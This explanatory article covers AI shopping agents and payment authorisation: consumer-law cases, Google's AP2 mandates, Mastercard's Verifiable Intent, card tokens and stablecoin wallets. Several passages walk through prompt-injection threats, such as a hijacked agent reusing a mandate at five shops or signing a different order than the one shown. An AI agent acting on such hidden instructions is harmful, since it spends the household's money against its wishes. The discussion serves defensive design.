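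Google's version requires the user to approve every purchase. Google's *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* introduced a feature that tracks an item in a particular size and colour and notifies the user when the price falls far enough. Google buys the item from the merchant after the user confirms the purchase and shipping details. An earlier Google help page explains that the target price excludes shipping and tax. An item with a $15 target might cost $22 in total, but the user can see this before agreeing. According to Google's current help page, the purchase goes through only if the final price is no higher than the total the user confirmed.

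| Service | What the user agrees to | What can still change | Notice | How to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribe & Save | A product at regular intervals | Price, discount, seller, shipping charge | Email before delivery | Skip or cancel before the cut-off |
| Dash Replenishment | Reordering when stock is low | Date and price | Depends on the settings | Turn off smart reordering |
| Amazon's automatic buying | A product at a target price | Date, and any price below the target | Notification after the order | Withdraw the request, or cancel the order within 24 hours |
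| Google's agentic checkout | One purchase at a confirmed total | The price, but only downwards | Request before the purchase | Don't confirm |

Google plans to go further. *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (Google, 2026), published in May, describes users telling an agent which brands and products they want and how much it can spend. The agent then buys when it finds a match. Google said it would bring the underlying payment protocol, AP2, to its products in the coming months, starting with its agent Gemini Spark. The Universal Cart, which tracks prices across several shops, became available in the US on 15 October (Ganapathy, 2026, *An intelligent new shopping cart*).

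This kind of instruction makes substitutions harder to control. A Subscribe & Save customer chooses the backup product in advance, but an agent with permission to buy "detergent" from a particular brand might replace an unscented liquid with a scented one, which could be serious if someone in the household has an allergy. Listing the acceptable substitutes beforehand would be safer.

### The Dash button and the Munich ruling

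Amazon's Dash button, an earlier attempt at easy reordering, led to a court ruling on what customers need to know when they order. The button was a small wireless device that customers could stick to a coffee machine or washing machine. One press ordered a product they had selected during set-up. In Germany it cost €4.99, which Amazon credited against purchases, according to *Verbot von Amazon Dash-Button* (Becker, 2019).

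The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia sued, and on 10 January 2019 the Higher Regional Court in Munich upheld a ban. The judgment, OLG München's *Unzulässigkeit des Angebots eines "Dash Buttons" für Bestellungen bei Amazon* (2019), applies the German Civil Code's rules for online orders. These require a seller to give the main details immediately before the consumer orders, and to label the order button to make clear that pressing it creates a duty to pay. The Dash button showed no price when the consumer ordered and, as Osborne Clarke's *German court upholds decision that the Amazon Dash button breaches consumer law* (2019) notes, had no "pay now" label.

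The missing price mattered more because the order could change after set-up. The Associated Press' *Court orders Amazon to end Wi-Fi button purchases in Germany* (2019) reports the court's finding that Amazon reserved the right to change the price, the delivery cost and even the brand. A customer pressing a button for their usual coffee might get a different brand at a different price.

Amazon did provide information at other times, but according to the law firm Stadler Völkel, the lower court had already held that details given during set-up didn't carry over to later orders and that a notification after the press came too late. Customers using the app could also cancel free of charge within 15 minutes, but in Stadler Völkel's account of the appeal, this didn't change the outcome because pressing the button was enough to start an order.

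Amazon also argued that the rules didn't apply. According to Legal Patent, it compared the orders to regular deliveries of food and household goods, which are exempt, and said the button wasn't electronic commerce because it couldn't send information over the internet by itself. Both Munich courts sided with the consumer association. The appeal judgment wasn't yet final in January 2019, and Amazon planned to challenge the court's refusal to allow a further appeal. In Austria, the Vienna Commercial Court found similar faults, and the ruling became final when Amazon withdrew its appeal, according to the consumer association VKI (2021).

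Amazon had already stopped selling the buttons in February 2019 and planned to stop accepting orders from them on 31 August, according to The Verge's *Amazon will stop taking orders from Dash buttons*. In a statement that GeekWire published, Amazon pointed to devices that reorder automatically "so customers don't have to think at all about restocking". In Amazon (2022), an Amazon manager said the button's drawback was that customers had to track their supplies and remember to press it. The German courts had objected that customers knew too little when they pressed it. Automatic reordering removes the press, which solves Amazon's problem but also removes the moment when the courts wanted customers to see the price.

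This makes the ruling awkward for shopping agents, although it didn't concern one. If a court treats the household's original permission as the order, the household agreed before anybody knew the price. If it treats each later purchase as a new order, the agent sees the price but the household may not. The Munich judges didn't have to decide whether software can receive the required information for a consumer. A shop would be safest sending the details to a person and waiting for a reply, but that brings back the approval step.

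### Joining and leaving Amazon Prime

Users also need to know that they are granting a continuing permission, and to be able to end it. The largest US case about this concerned Amazon Prime memberships. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025), which enforces US consumer protection law, Amazon enrolled millions of people in Prime without their consent and knowingly made it hard to cancel.

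During sign-up, one button for declining Prime read "No, I don't want Free Shipping", so shoppers had to reject a benefit to avoid a recurring charge. To leave, members had to go through a multi-step process called "Iliad", which the FTC said Amazon had designed to suppress cancellations. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) also quotes an internal comment describing unwanted enrolments as "an unspoken cancer".

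The jury trial began on 22 September 2025, and the parties settled on its fourth day, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion for customers. Two executives don't have to pay anything but must comply with the order for three years. Consumers' Checkbook notes that Amazon didn't admit wrongdoing.

The settlement requires Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime and to disclose the cost, automatic renewal and cancellation procedure before customers enrol. Members must be able to cancel through the same method they used to join. Under a similar rule for shopping agents, a household that could grant permission with two taps in an app would be able to withdraw it in the same app, without calling anyone.

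The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million consumers, according to TV Technology's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Case*. That figure includes people who never meant to join and people whose cancellations were delayed, so it doesn't measure how many people forget their subscriptions. The Hermans' complaint attributes continued subscriptions to "consumer inertia" and quotes a 2025 paper by Gore and colleagues that attributes this inertia to habits of mind such as a preference for existing arrangements. The quoted passage doesn't measure the effect.

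### US rules on recurring charges

American regulators call these arrangements negative options. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) defines them as arrangements in which the seller treats a customer's silence or inaction as consent to a charge. The main federal law on them for online sales is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which requires sellers to disclose the important terms clearly, obtain express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges.

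In 2024 the FTC adopted a broader "click-to-cancel" rule with similar duties. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before it was due to take effect, because the agency hadn't followed the required procedure, as Lerman Senter explains. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*, the decision restored the original 1973 rule, which covers only plans where the seller announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer declines.

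The FTC restarted its rulemaking on 11 March 2026 with an advance notice, which asks for the public's views before the agency proposes a rule. It accepted comments until 13 April, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). Meanwhile, it continues to enforce ROSCA and its general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Roughly 30 states also have laws on the subject, according to Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026). A New York City rule that took effect on 1 October 2026 requires businesses to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up, as Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett reported in *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* (2026).

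None of this guarantees a stable price. In a 2021 policy statement that the Hermans' lawyers cite, the FTC includes the amount or range of costs among the minimum disclosures under ROSCA and rejects disclosures that customers must click a link to see. The lawyers argue that Amazon put its price-change warnings behind such links. If they win, sellers may have to explain more prominently that prices can rise, but they could still raise them.

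The rules are also written for cases where the seller holds the customer's continuing permission. If the household's agent places a new order every month, the shop may see only ordinary purchases, with no subscription to explain or cancel. The company that runs the agent holds the permission, and it's unclear how far rules about sellers' recurring charges apply to a company that doesn't sell the detergent.

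An agent looking for the lowest price could sign the household up to Subscribe & Save for the discount. The household would then have given two permissions, one to the agent and one to Amazon. If the household switched off the agent, the detergent would keep coming until somebody cancelled the subscription too.

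## Writing the permission as a signed mandate

So far the household's permission is only a sentence that somebody typed to the agent. The shop that receives the agent's order and the card's bank can't see that sentence, so they have to trust that a person allowed the purchase. A mandate gives them a record to check, usually digitally signed, of what the agent may buy and on what conditions.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer uses a private key to sign a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if even one character of the document has changed.

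Google's AP2 makes a good worked case because its full specification is public.

### AP2 from 2025 to 2026

Google launched AP2 on 16 September 2025 with the backing of more than 60 merchants and financial institutions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Agent Payments Protocol provides a framework for AI* (2025). Version 0.1 had three kinds of mandate. Users signed a cart mandate, which gave the exact goods, price and delivery address, if they were present, or an intent mandate if they would be absent. A payment mandate showed the card network and issuer that an AI agent was involved and whether the user was present.

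The intent mandate relied heavily on ordinary language. It contained the agent's restatement of the request, which AP2 called "prompt playback", along with an expiry time and criteria such as whether the purchase was refundable. In the specification's example, a user wants two tickets for a concert in Las Vegas, as close to the stage as possible, for at most $1,000. If three kinds of seat fit the request, the merchant could bring the user back to choose or sell the cheapest. The merchant therefore had to interpret the user's wishes. The roadmap left recurring payments and full support for absent users to later versions.

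Version 0.2 came out when Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association that promotes passkeys as a replacement for passwords. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents payment while the user is absent as the main new feature. This version replaces the cart and intent mandates with a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy. The payment mandate now covers how the agent may pay. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate states conditions for future purchases, which software can test without interpreting prose. A closed mandate authorises one finished basket or payment.

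The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on 28 April that its payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, would review AP2 and develop it further. AP2 is a starting point for a FIDO standard and may change a good deal. In December 2026 its documentation still describes version 0.2. A second FIDO group, chaired by people from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how users can securely delegate tasks to agents.

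### The five roles

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles. The shopping agent finds products and completes the purchase. The credential provider, often a digital wallet, holds the user's payment methods and releases a payment token. The merchant and its payment processor do roughly what they do in any card payment. The trusted surface is the screen where the user reads and approves a mandate.

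The trusted surface must use ordinary code, not a language model, to display the mandate, obtain the user's consent and create the signature. The other four roles may use a language model to communicate, but they must also check mandates with ordinary code. AP2 sets these rules because it assumes nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker. If the model that had just read a dishonest coffee seller's page also controlled the approval screen, it could show the household one order and sign another.

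One company can take several roles. The trusted surface might be part of a bank's app, a phone or a browser, or it might be a separate part of the shopping agent's own app. In that last case, the household depends on the agent's maker to keep the model from accessing the signing key.

### A coffee order while nobody is watching

A purchase with the user absent goes like this:

1. The household tells the agent what it wants. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
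2. The trusted surface displays both drafts, checks the user's identity, for example with a fingerprint, and signs them. Each mandate contains the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it. The payment mandate also contains a hash of the checkout mandate, a short code computed from its text that changes if the text does.
3. Some days later, the agent fills a basket. The shop returns a signed checkout showing, say, one bag of coffee for $42 including delivery.
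4. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this basket and signs both with its own key. Each contains the hash of the shop's checkout.
5. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates. It checks the signatures, tests the amount and the shop against the household's conditions, and issues a payment token.
6. The shop receives the token and both checkout mandates. It checks that the hash matches its current basket and that the goods meet the household's conditions.
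7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and processes the payment. The processor and the shop each return a signed receipt.

The shop therefore takes over the shopper's final check of the basket, since it can see both the goods and the list of what the household permits. But the shop earns money only if the basket passes, so a careless shop might not check thoroughly. The signed records would at least help to show that in a later dispute.

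The agent reveals only the parts of an open mandate that each party needs. A shop on a list of five learns that it is on the list but not which other four shops are. The household's price limit is harder to hide because it is in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment processor, and some shops process their own payments. Such a shop could learn that the household will pay up to $60 and use this when it prices the next basket.

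A shop or wallet must treat any condition it doesn't recognise as failed. The purchase can still go ahead if the user comes back and personally approves the finished basket.

### The household's permission in AP2's terms

AP2's *Payment Mandate* and the matching page on checkout mandates define the conditions, or constraints, that a mandate can include. The household could write its permission for January 2027 as follows, with amounts in US cents.

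| Constraint | What it tests | The household's mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants and payees | Whether the shop is on a list | Two named shops |
| Line items | Whether the basket holds acceptable product IDs in the required quantity | One unit of the usual detergent or the usual coffee |
| Amount range | Whether one payment is within a minimum and maximum | Maximum 6000 |
| Recurrence | How often, and optionally how many times, the agent may reuse the payment mandate | On demand |
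| Budget | Whether all payments together stay within a total | Maximum 15000 |
| Execution date | Whether the payment falls within a set period | 1 to 31 January |
| Expiry | Whether the mandate is still valid | End of 31 January |

Filling in this table settles questions that the original sentence left open. The amount range applies to the final payment, so delivery and tax count towards the $60. The $55 bag of rare beans isn't allowed because its ID isn't on the list.

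The permission is also much narrower now, because "detergent" means particular products at two shops. Shops often use their own product codes, so the household may need to list the same bottle twice. The agent also can't switch to a cheaper new brand until somebody signs another mandate.

The line-item test is also literal. If the household made detergent and coffee separate entries, every basket would have to contain both. Listing them as alternatives in one entry, as in the table, allows one bottle or one bag per order but never two bags. The household could leave out the line items, but then the agent could buy anything the two shops sell.

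The units also need care. The amount range takes a whole number of cents, yet AP2's short example gives a maximum of 100.50. The budget rule doesn't specify a unit, and its example of 1000.00 looks like dollars. A wallet that read the household's 15000 as dollars instead of cents would allow $15,000 of spending instead of $150.

### Does the budget start again each month?

It doesn't. A payment passes the budget test if

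new payment + all earlier payments under the mandate ≤ budget.

After orders of $42 and $58, the total stands at 10000 cents. A further order of $60 would bring the total to 16000, so that order fails. The rule has no time period, so the total doesn't reset to zero on 1 February. The rule also doesn't subtract refunds, so a $42 bag of coffee that the household returned would still count against the budget.

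One long mandate therefore can't express "$150 a month". The household could sign a mandate for the whole year with a budget of $1,800, but the agent could then spend all of it on 30 orders in January. The recurrence constraint doesn't solve this. Its "monthly" setting allows one payment a month, so if the agent had just bought detergent, it couldn't buy coffee until the next month. With "biweekly", the agent could pay $60 on the 1st, 15th and 29th, a total of $180. A new mandate every month would impose the right limit, but somebody would have to sign twelve of them a year.

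Other payment systems do reset their limits. The payments company Dakota does so at calendar boundaries, because a rolling 30-day period could block a payment due on the 15th of every month when a month is short. It uses Coordinated Universal Time, so a payment just after midnight on 1 August in a place one hour ahead counts towards July. Dakota also carries past spending over when a customer amends a mandate, so an agent that has spent 9,000 of a 10,000 limit has 11,000 left if the customer raises the limit to 20,000. In AP2, each mandate has its own running total. If the household signed a second January mandate while the first was still valid, the agent would have two budgets of $150.

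Somebody also has to keep the running total, and AP2 doesn't assign that job to any one role. The credential provider, the card network and the payment processor must all check payment mandates, and the agent keeps receipts. The credential provider seems the best choice, since it sees each request before it releases a token. But if the mandate allows cards from two wallets, each wallet may count only its own payments, and each may then let through $150.

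Some software doesn't enforce the total. According to Farigate's documentation, its gate for checking agents' actions records AP2's budget and recurrence constraints but doesn't enforce them yet. The household should find out whether its wallet adds up the payments before relying on the $150 limit.

### Why repeat orders fit badly

The recurrence constraint lets an agent use one payment mandate many times, but the checkout mandate has no equivalent. According to a note in the specification, the line-item test doesn't support splitting one open checkout mandate across several checkouts; later extensions could, but their designers would have to consider how to prevent duplicate orders.

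A bigger obstacle is the more general rule that an agent, after presenting an open mandate, must not present another until it has a receipt rejecting the first attempt. Read literally, this rule would block every coffee order after the household's first successful one. That would make the recurrence constraint pointless, so AP2's designers presumably intended an exception, but the text doesn't provide one. The household also can't combine a reusable payment mandate with a new checkout mandate for each order, because every open payment mandate must refer to one specific open checkout mandate.

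Version 0.2 therefore suits a single errand, such as buying concert tickets when they go on sale, better than it suits standing spending authority. Under its guidance on expiry, an open mandate should last only as long as the agent needs to complete the task, and the ones in the worked examples expire after an hour. A household that wants its coffee reordered all month needs a mandate that lasts hundreds of times longer.

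The household could avoid this by signing three single-use pairs of mandates on 1 January, since AP2 allows one approval request to cover several mandates. Each pair would consist of a checkout mandate and a payment mandate. Two pairs would allow up to $60 each and the third up to $30. Nobody would need to keep a running total, because the three maximums add up to $150. The agent would lose some freedom, since it couldn't place three orders of $50, and the household would have more to read before signing.

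### How AP2 tries to stop double spending

The strict rule on reuse exists because a hijacked agent could take one open mandate to five shops at the same moment. Each shop would find a valid signature and an acceptable basket, because it can't see the other four orders.

AP2 makes the shopping agent's ordinary code, rather than its language model, mainly responsible for preventing this. Before signing a closed mandate, the code should check whether an earlier one is still pending or has already succeeded. The model must not be able to alter the receipts used for this check. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may also reject overlapping mandates, but the specification doesn't require them to. The household's protection against five simultaneous orders therefore depends mostly on how well the agent's maker has written its software.

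If a shop accepts an order but the receipt never arrives, the agent can't tell whether the order succeeded. It shouldn't try again, because the household could receive its coffee twice. Someone may have to check by hand whether the coffee is coming, but that is better than a duplicate order.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key signed a particular text and that the text hasn't changed since. In one of AP2's two models, the user signs with a credential from an outside issuer that merchants trust. In the other, the agent's maker signs after obtaining the user's consent. That signature shows only that the maker vouches for the consent, so each merchant has to decide which makers to trust.

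The user may also sign something other than what they meant, because the shopping agent drafts the mandate. Each acceptable item has an ID and a title, such as "unscented laundry liquid". The household reads the title, but the shop's line-item test compares only the ID. An agent that made a mistake or obeyed a hidden instruction could pair that title with the ID of a scented liquid. The household would approve the mandate, and the scented liquid would pass the test. The trusted surface could catch this by looking up the ID with the shop before asking for a signature, but AP2 doesn't list that check among the surface's duties.

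Some wishes, such as "good value", don't translate into conditions. The $30 bottle of laundry liquid that another shop sells for $18 would pass every test in the table. The household could replace the phrase with a number, such as a maximum of 25 cents a wash, but then the shop's checkout has to state the number of washes in machine-readable form. The household could also cap the price at 15% above the last one a person approved, which would allow $20.70 if that price was $18. This works only in a mandate for that bottle alone, because the amount range covers the whole payment.

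A condition such as "the lowest price at any of three shops" is harder still. The shop that receives the order can't confirm its rivals' prices and has an incentive to accept the order anyway. The agent could compare the prices itself, but then the household would have to trust the agent's comparison, and the mandate was supposed to reduce the need for that trust.

"Nothing nonrefundable" is closer to something a machine can check. Version 0.1 listed refundability as a possible criterion in an intent mandate, but version 0.2 has no constraint for it. In one worked example, the shop's signed checkout contains the words "30-day returns". A person can understand that, but it leaves open whether an opened bag of coffee qualifies and who pays the postage. A usable condition would need separate fields for the number of days, the share of the price refunded and any exceptions.

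AP2 does let developers add such a constraint if they specify its name, data format and how to test it. But a shop that hasn't adopted the new constraint must treat it as failed, so a household that insisted on refunds would at first find few places to shop. A refund requirement would have stopped the agent in Wagman's example from booking nonrefundable flights, but the agent could still have booked refundable ones for the wrong weekend unless the mandate also gave the dates.

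In its newsletter on payments by agents, Mastercard describes the same difficulty, calling "translating delegated intent into enforceable constraints before money moves" the decisive challenge.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard published its own format in March 2026, having developed it with Google, and has also contributed it to the FIDO Alliance. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes a draft, version 0.1, with up to three signed layers:

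- The credential provider signs the first, which links the user's card to a key on the user's device and lasts about a year.
- The user signs the second, which sets the conditions. When the agent is to act alone, it lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
- The agent signs the third, which contains the final basket and payment and lasts about five minutes.

The agent's layer has two parts, one for the merchant and one for the card network. Both refer to the same checkout, so nobody can attach the payment to a different basket.

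For the household, the main difference from AP2 is Mastercard's 30-day maximum. AP2 recommends a short expiry but sets no maximum. Mastercard lists automated replenishment as a use, but the household would have to renew its permission about once a month. That suits a monthly budget, because each renewal could start a new $150. It also limits how long the agent can keep buying coffee if the household forgets about the permission.

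Verifiable Intent also specifies which conditions software can enforce. These include amounts, payees and merchants, but not a product's name, brand, colour or size, which only provide context. If someone in the household is allergic to scented detergent, writing "unscented" in the description wouldn't stop the agent from buying a scented bottle. The household could list the acceptable items instead, but it would again have to find the right product codes. "Good value" is no easier to express here than in AP2.

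Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that coordinates the parties and Verifiable Intent as the layer that supplies the evidence. But AP2's signed mandates and receipts are also evidence, so the two overlap more than his description suggests. Neither specification settles how to decide a dispute.

Card companies will also need a way to pass this information along. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, issuers and networks don't routinely exchange details of what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which manages the EMV card specifications, has released for comment a draft framework meant to give them access to those details when an agent pays by card. At present, an issuer that hasn't seen the mandate might decline the household's valid $42 coffee order because it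 looks like theft.

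## Giving the agent a way to pay: cards, tokens and wallets

A signed mandate records what the household allowed, but to buy the coffee, the agent also needs a payment method the shop accepts. The options range from the household's ordinary card number to a wallet of digital dollars, and they differ in how much a thief or a faulty agent could spend and whether anyone can get the money back.

### From a card number to a digital wallet

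The simplest option is to give the agent the number, expiry date and security code of the household's card. This exposes the most money. The issuer enforces the card's credit limit, perhaps $5,000, but not the $60 and $150 limits, which exist only in the agent's instructions. A thief who copies the details can try them at almost any online shop until somebody notices. The household can dispute the charges, but then has to update the card details everywhere they are saved.

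A virtual card is a second card number that draws on the same account. The company that issues it can usually cap its spending and may be able to lock it to one shop. With a cap of $150 a month, a thief could take at most $150 before the next month began. The household could cancel the number without replacing its main card, and could normally still dispute a charge. But anyone who has the number can spend up to the cap at any shop the card allows.

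A payment token bound to an agent is harder to steal. It typically works like this:

1. The user adds a card to the agent's wallet, and the wallet asks the card network for a token. The issuer may first check that the cardholder is asking, for example with a one-time code.
2. The network creates a substitute number. It stores the link to the real card, along with restrictions such as which agent may use the token.
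3. When the agent buys something, the wallet obtains a security code that is valid only for that payment. The shop sends this code with the token.
4. The network checks the code and the restrictions, looks up the real card and forwards the request to the issuer, which approves or declines it.

A copied token is of little use without a fresh code. But a dishonest coffee seller who tricks the agent with a hidden instruction doesn't need to copy the token, because the agent will request the code itself. The network and issuer can still enforce spending limits, and the household can dispute the charge.

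Replacing the card may not stop the agent from buying, because card networks can link the existing token to the new card so that people don't have to update their subscriptions. A household that wants to stop its agent should cancel the token.

A token can also be valid for only one merchant and amount, such as $42 at the coffee shop within the next hour. The company that issued the token refuses any other use, so a thief could at most pay that shop $42. Disputes work as they do for other card payments. Standing spending authority is harder to support this way because each order needs a new token. If no person approves each order, software has to request the tokens, and anyone who controls that software can keep requesting them. The $150 limit then depends on the system that issues the tokens, however narrow each token is.

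With a prepaid balance, the household could load $150 on the first of the month, and the provider would decline any payment larger than what was left. Nobody would have to interpret a mandate or add up earlier orders. A thief could take only the remaining balance, unless the household had turned on automatic top-ups, in which case the thief could also take each refill. A prepaid card on a major network usually has a dispute process through which a payment can be reversed, but a shop's own gift balance may be covered only by the shop's refund policy.

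The last option is a wallet of stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuer tries to keep each one worth a fixed amount, usually $1. The wallet pays by signing a transfer with a private key. Some wallets check each transfer against limits before signing it. Without those checks, the agent can spend the whole balance. A thief who obtains the key can send everything anywhere in the world. Stablecoin payments have no chargebacks, so the household normally depends on the recipient to return the money. It might recover $500 stolen through its card more easily than $150 stolen from its wallet.

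The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* cites a survey by the payments company Worldpay in which 58% of UK consumers said it was essential to be able to cancel an agent's purchase within 24 hours, and 46% wanted clear spending limits.

### The card networks' schemes

Visa Intelligent Commerce is a set of services for purchases by agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* describes tokens bound to a specific agent, authorisation, agent identification and fraud monitoring. Users can set spending caps, restrict merchants and choose when the agent must ask for approval. According to Quartz, they can also restrict the types of merchant, though blocking liquor stores wouldn't stop the household's agent from buying gin at a supermarket.

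When Visa announced its partnership with OpenAI in June 2026, the company wrote on its product page that the system was "currently in the process of deployment" and might not end up with every feature described. By November, Visa tokens were being used to pay for purchases in Google's Gemini and ChatGPT Wallet.

Mastercard Agent Pay takes a similar approach. Mastercard registers agents and issues them tokens, and its Verifiable Intent format can record what the user allowed. Ortutay and Sweet reported in June that Mastercard was introducing its shopping features on a smaller scale than Visa was. Mastercard had also announced agent purchasing for businesses, giving the example of a coffee shop that authorises an agent to buy web and advertising services for a campaign.

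American Express launched its programme, ACE, in April 2026, with purchase protection that covers agents' errors. When American Express is also the card's issuer, it can check both the token's restrictions and the account's history. UnionPay, the Chinese network, launched its own protocol the same month after a pilot in Hong Kong.

The networks supply the means of payment, but the app that runs the agent largely decides whether the user has to be present for a purchase. One app could let the agent pay with a Visa card while the user is away, while another could require the user's fingerprint to use the same card.

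### A merchant's own checkout, and payment by web request

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe, lets an agent use a merchant's checkout. The agent sends the chosen items, and the merchant returns the price, delivery options and total. Once the user confirms, the platform that holds the card obtains a shared payment token and passes it to the merchant. The merchant then charges the token through its payment processor.

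Stripe limits each shared payment token to one seller, a maximum amount and a period of time. If the household approved $42 and the shop then tried to add $5 for delivery, a token with a $42 maximum would not cover the charge. These limits wouldn't stop the agent from buying the wrong coffee at the right price.

x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, has no card or checkout page. It takes its name from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved decades ago but which websites rarely used. An agent requests something from a server, such as a page of price data. The server replies with code 402, a price and an address for payment. The agent's wallet signs a payment, usually in stablecoins, and the agent repeats the request with the payment attached. The server or an intermediary checks the payment, settles it and delivers the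 data.

In the standard fixed-price version, the signature covers the amount and the recipient, so the server can't raise the price afterwards. The agent doesn't need an account with the seller. This method suits very small purchases, for which a card's fixed fees would cost more than the goods. It works less well for coffee, because the household pays days before delivery and can't reverse the charge if the parcel never arrives. An agent that mistakenly repeated a one-cent request 10,000 times would also spend $100, even though each payment was far below the household's $60 limit.

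| Scheme | User present or absent | Repeat purchases | Who enforces limits | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Either, depending on the user's settings and the app | Possible within the user's limits | Visa and the issuer | Visa tokens work in Gemini and ChatGPT Wallet in the US |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Either, depending on the app | Up to 30 days under Verifiable Intent's draft | Mastercard and the issuer | Mastercard tokens work in the same two products |
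| American Express ACE | Depends on the app | Depends on the app | American Express, often as both network and issuer | Launched in April; cards work in ChatGPT Wallet |
| ACP with shared payment tokens | Present in Instant Checkout | A new token for each order | The token's issuer, such as Stripe | Outlived Instant Checkout, its first major use |
| x402 | Can be absent | A new signed payment each time | The wallet's software, then its balance | Available, with little use in UK shops |
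| ChatGPT Wallet | Present | A new approval each time | The user approves the total; the network and issuer check the payment | US Pro subscribers only |

Having so many schemes is itself an obstacle. The Payments Association surveyed 100 senior finance and risk managers at UK online retailers, and 39% said uncertainty about which technical standards to adopt was holding back their preparations. No barrier was cited more often, though 34% cited a lack of regulatory guidance. It also found that neither the card networks' schemes nor protocols such as x402 had produced a meaningful volume of purchases by agents in the UK. The live deployments were in Latin America, Southeast Asia and parts of Europe.

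### From Instant Checkout to ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI has tried two different ways of letting ChatGPT pay. On 29 September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let logged-in US users, including those on the free plan, buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the chat. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT* (2025) described the launch as a direct challenge to Google. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches online shopping payment function for ChatGPT*, more than a million Shopify merchants were to follow. OpenAI and Stripe released ACP as open source at the same time as the launch.

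A month later PayPal agreed to put its digital wallet into ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *PayPal Reaches Deal to Put Digital Wallet Into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the deal would include PayPal's protections for buyers and sellers.

OpenAI retired Instant Checkout in March 2026, after about six months. Ortutay and Sweet report that it was prone to errors and that few merchants adopted it because OpenAI charged them 4% of each sale. On the household's $42 coffee order, that would be $1.68. A well-restricted payment token couldn't have solved these problems, because it doesn't change a merchant's fees and does very little to stop an agent from picking the wrong product.

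Under the June agreement with Visa, OpenAI no longer had to build the payment and fraud systems itself. Agents could in principle pay at more than 175 million merchant locations that accept Visa, instead of only at shops that had joined OpenAI's scheme. But the companies announced no launch date, fees or user interface, so shoppers could not use the arrangement for several months.

ChatGPT Wallet followed on 13 November, built with American Express and Mastercard as well as Visa. It works through dots, OpenAI's personal agents, and is open to US ChatGPT Pro subscribers aged 18 or over with an eligible US card. The user saves a card in the wallet at the start. For every order, the wallet then shows what is in the basket, the full price and which card will pay, and the user has to approve it with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. The card network issues the payment token only after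 this approval (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). OpenAI says the agent never has access to the actual card details, and the business doesn't see them.

Because of the order of these steps, the agent has no card number to give away if it reads a malicious page while comparing coffees. The token comes with its own card number, security code and expiry date, so a shop can take it through an ordinary card form. The wallet records what the user approved. The user keeps the card's rewards and its protection for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item.

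OpenAI isn't taking a share of purchases for now, which removes merchants' main complaint about Instant Checkout. It is also working with fraud-prevention firms, including Forter and Riskified, because a shop's risk system may reject a purchase the user has approved.

ChatGPT Wallet works only with OpenAI's own agents. MoonPay, another payments company, had unveiled a more general wallet, PayBox, in July. It is for Claude and ChatGPT users without technical skills, according to *MoonPay to launch universal AI shopping wallet* (Roberts, 2026).

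Standing spending authority would require advance approval, which OpenAI plans to add, with limits by amount, category or period. In the statement that Steele quotes, the company promises "enhanced safeguards", including biometric checks and clear records of authorization, but gives no date.

A card network can enforce a limit on the amount or the period, but it can't reliably enforce a category such as "coffee" without seeing the goods, so OpenAI or the shop would have to check the basket. The fingerprint scan, which at present confirms one basket, would confirm a set of limits under advance approval, and the agent might buy the $55 bag of rare beans before anyone had looked at it.

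### How a shop recognises an agent

Shops have long relied on software to identify itself. With each request, a browser or bot sends a user-agent string, a short line of text that names the program. A shop can use this string to admit or block an agent, but the developer chooses the text and can make an agent look like an ordinary browser. A website can also publish a robots.txt file asking certain bots to stay away. In November 2025, Amazon added two of OpenAI's bots to its file, including the one ChatGPT uses to look up live information. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that such requests aren't legally binding and that bots can ignore them.

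Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses digital signatures instead. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop, which looks up the agent's public key in a trusted directory. Each signature is tied to the shop's address and expires after a short time, so a thief can't reuse it at another shop or on another day. Visa's partners in the protocol include Microsoft, Stripe, Shopify and Worldpay.

A valid signature only identifies the agent that sent the request. The shop still needs the mandate to establish that the household wants the coffee, and its own fraud checks to check whether the agent has followed malicious instructions.

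Most shops can't yet identify agents with much confidence. In the Payments Association's survey, 58% of retailers believed that agents had already made purchases on their sites, but only 27% were sure and 31% suspected it. Some of those purchases may not have involved AI agents at all. Since the official schemes had almost no UK volume, most of those that did were probably made through ordinary web pages.

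### Why some shops refuse agents

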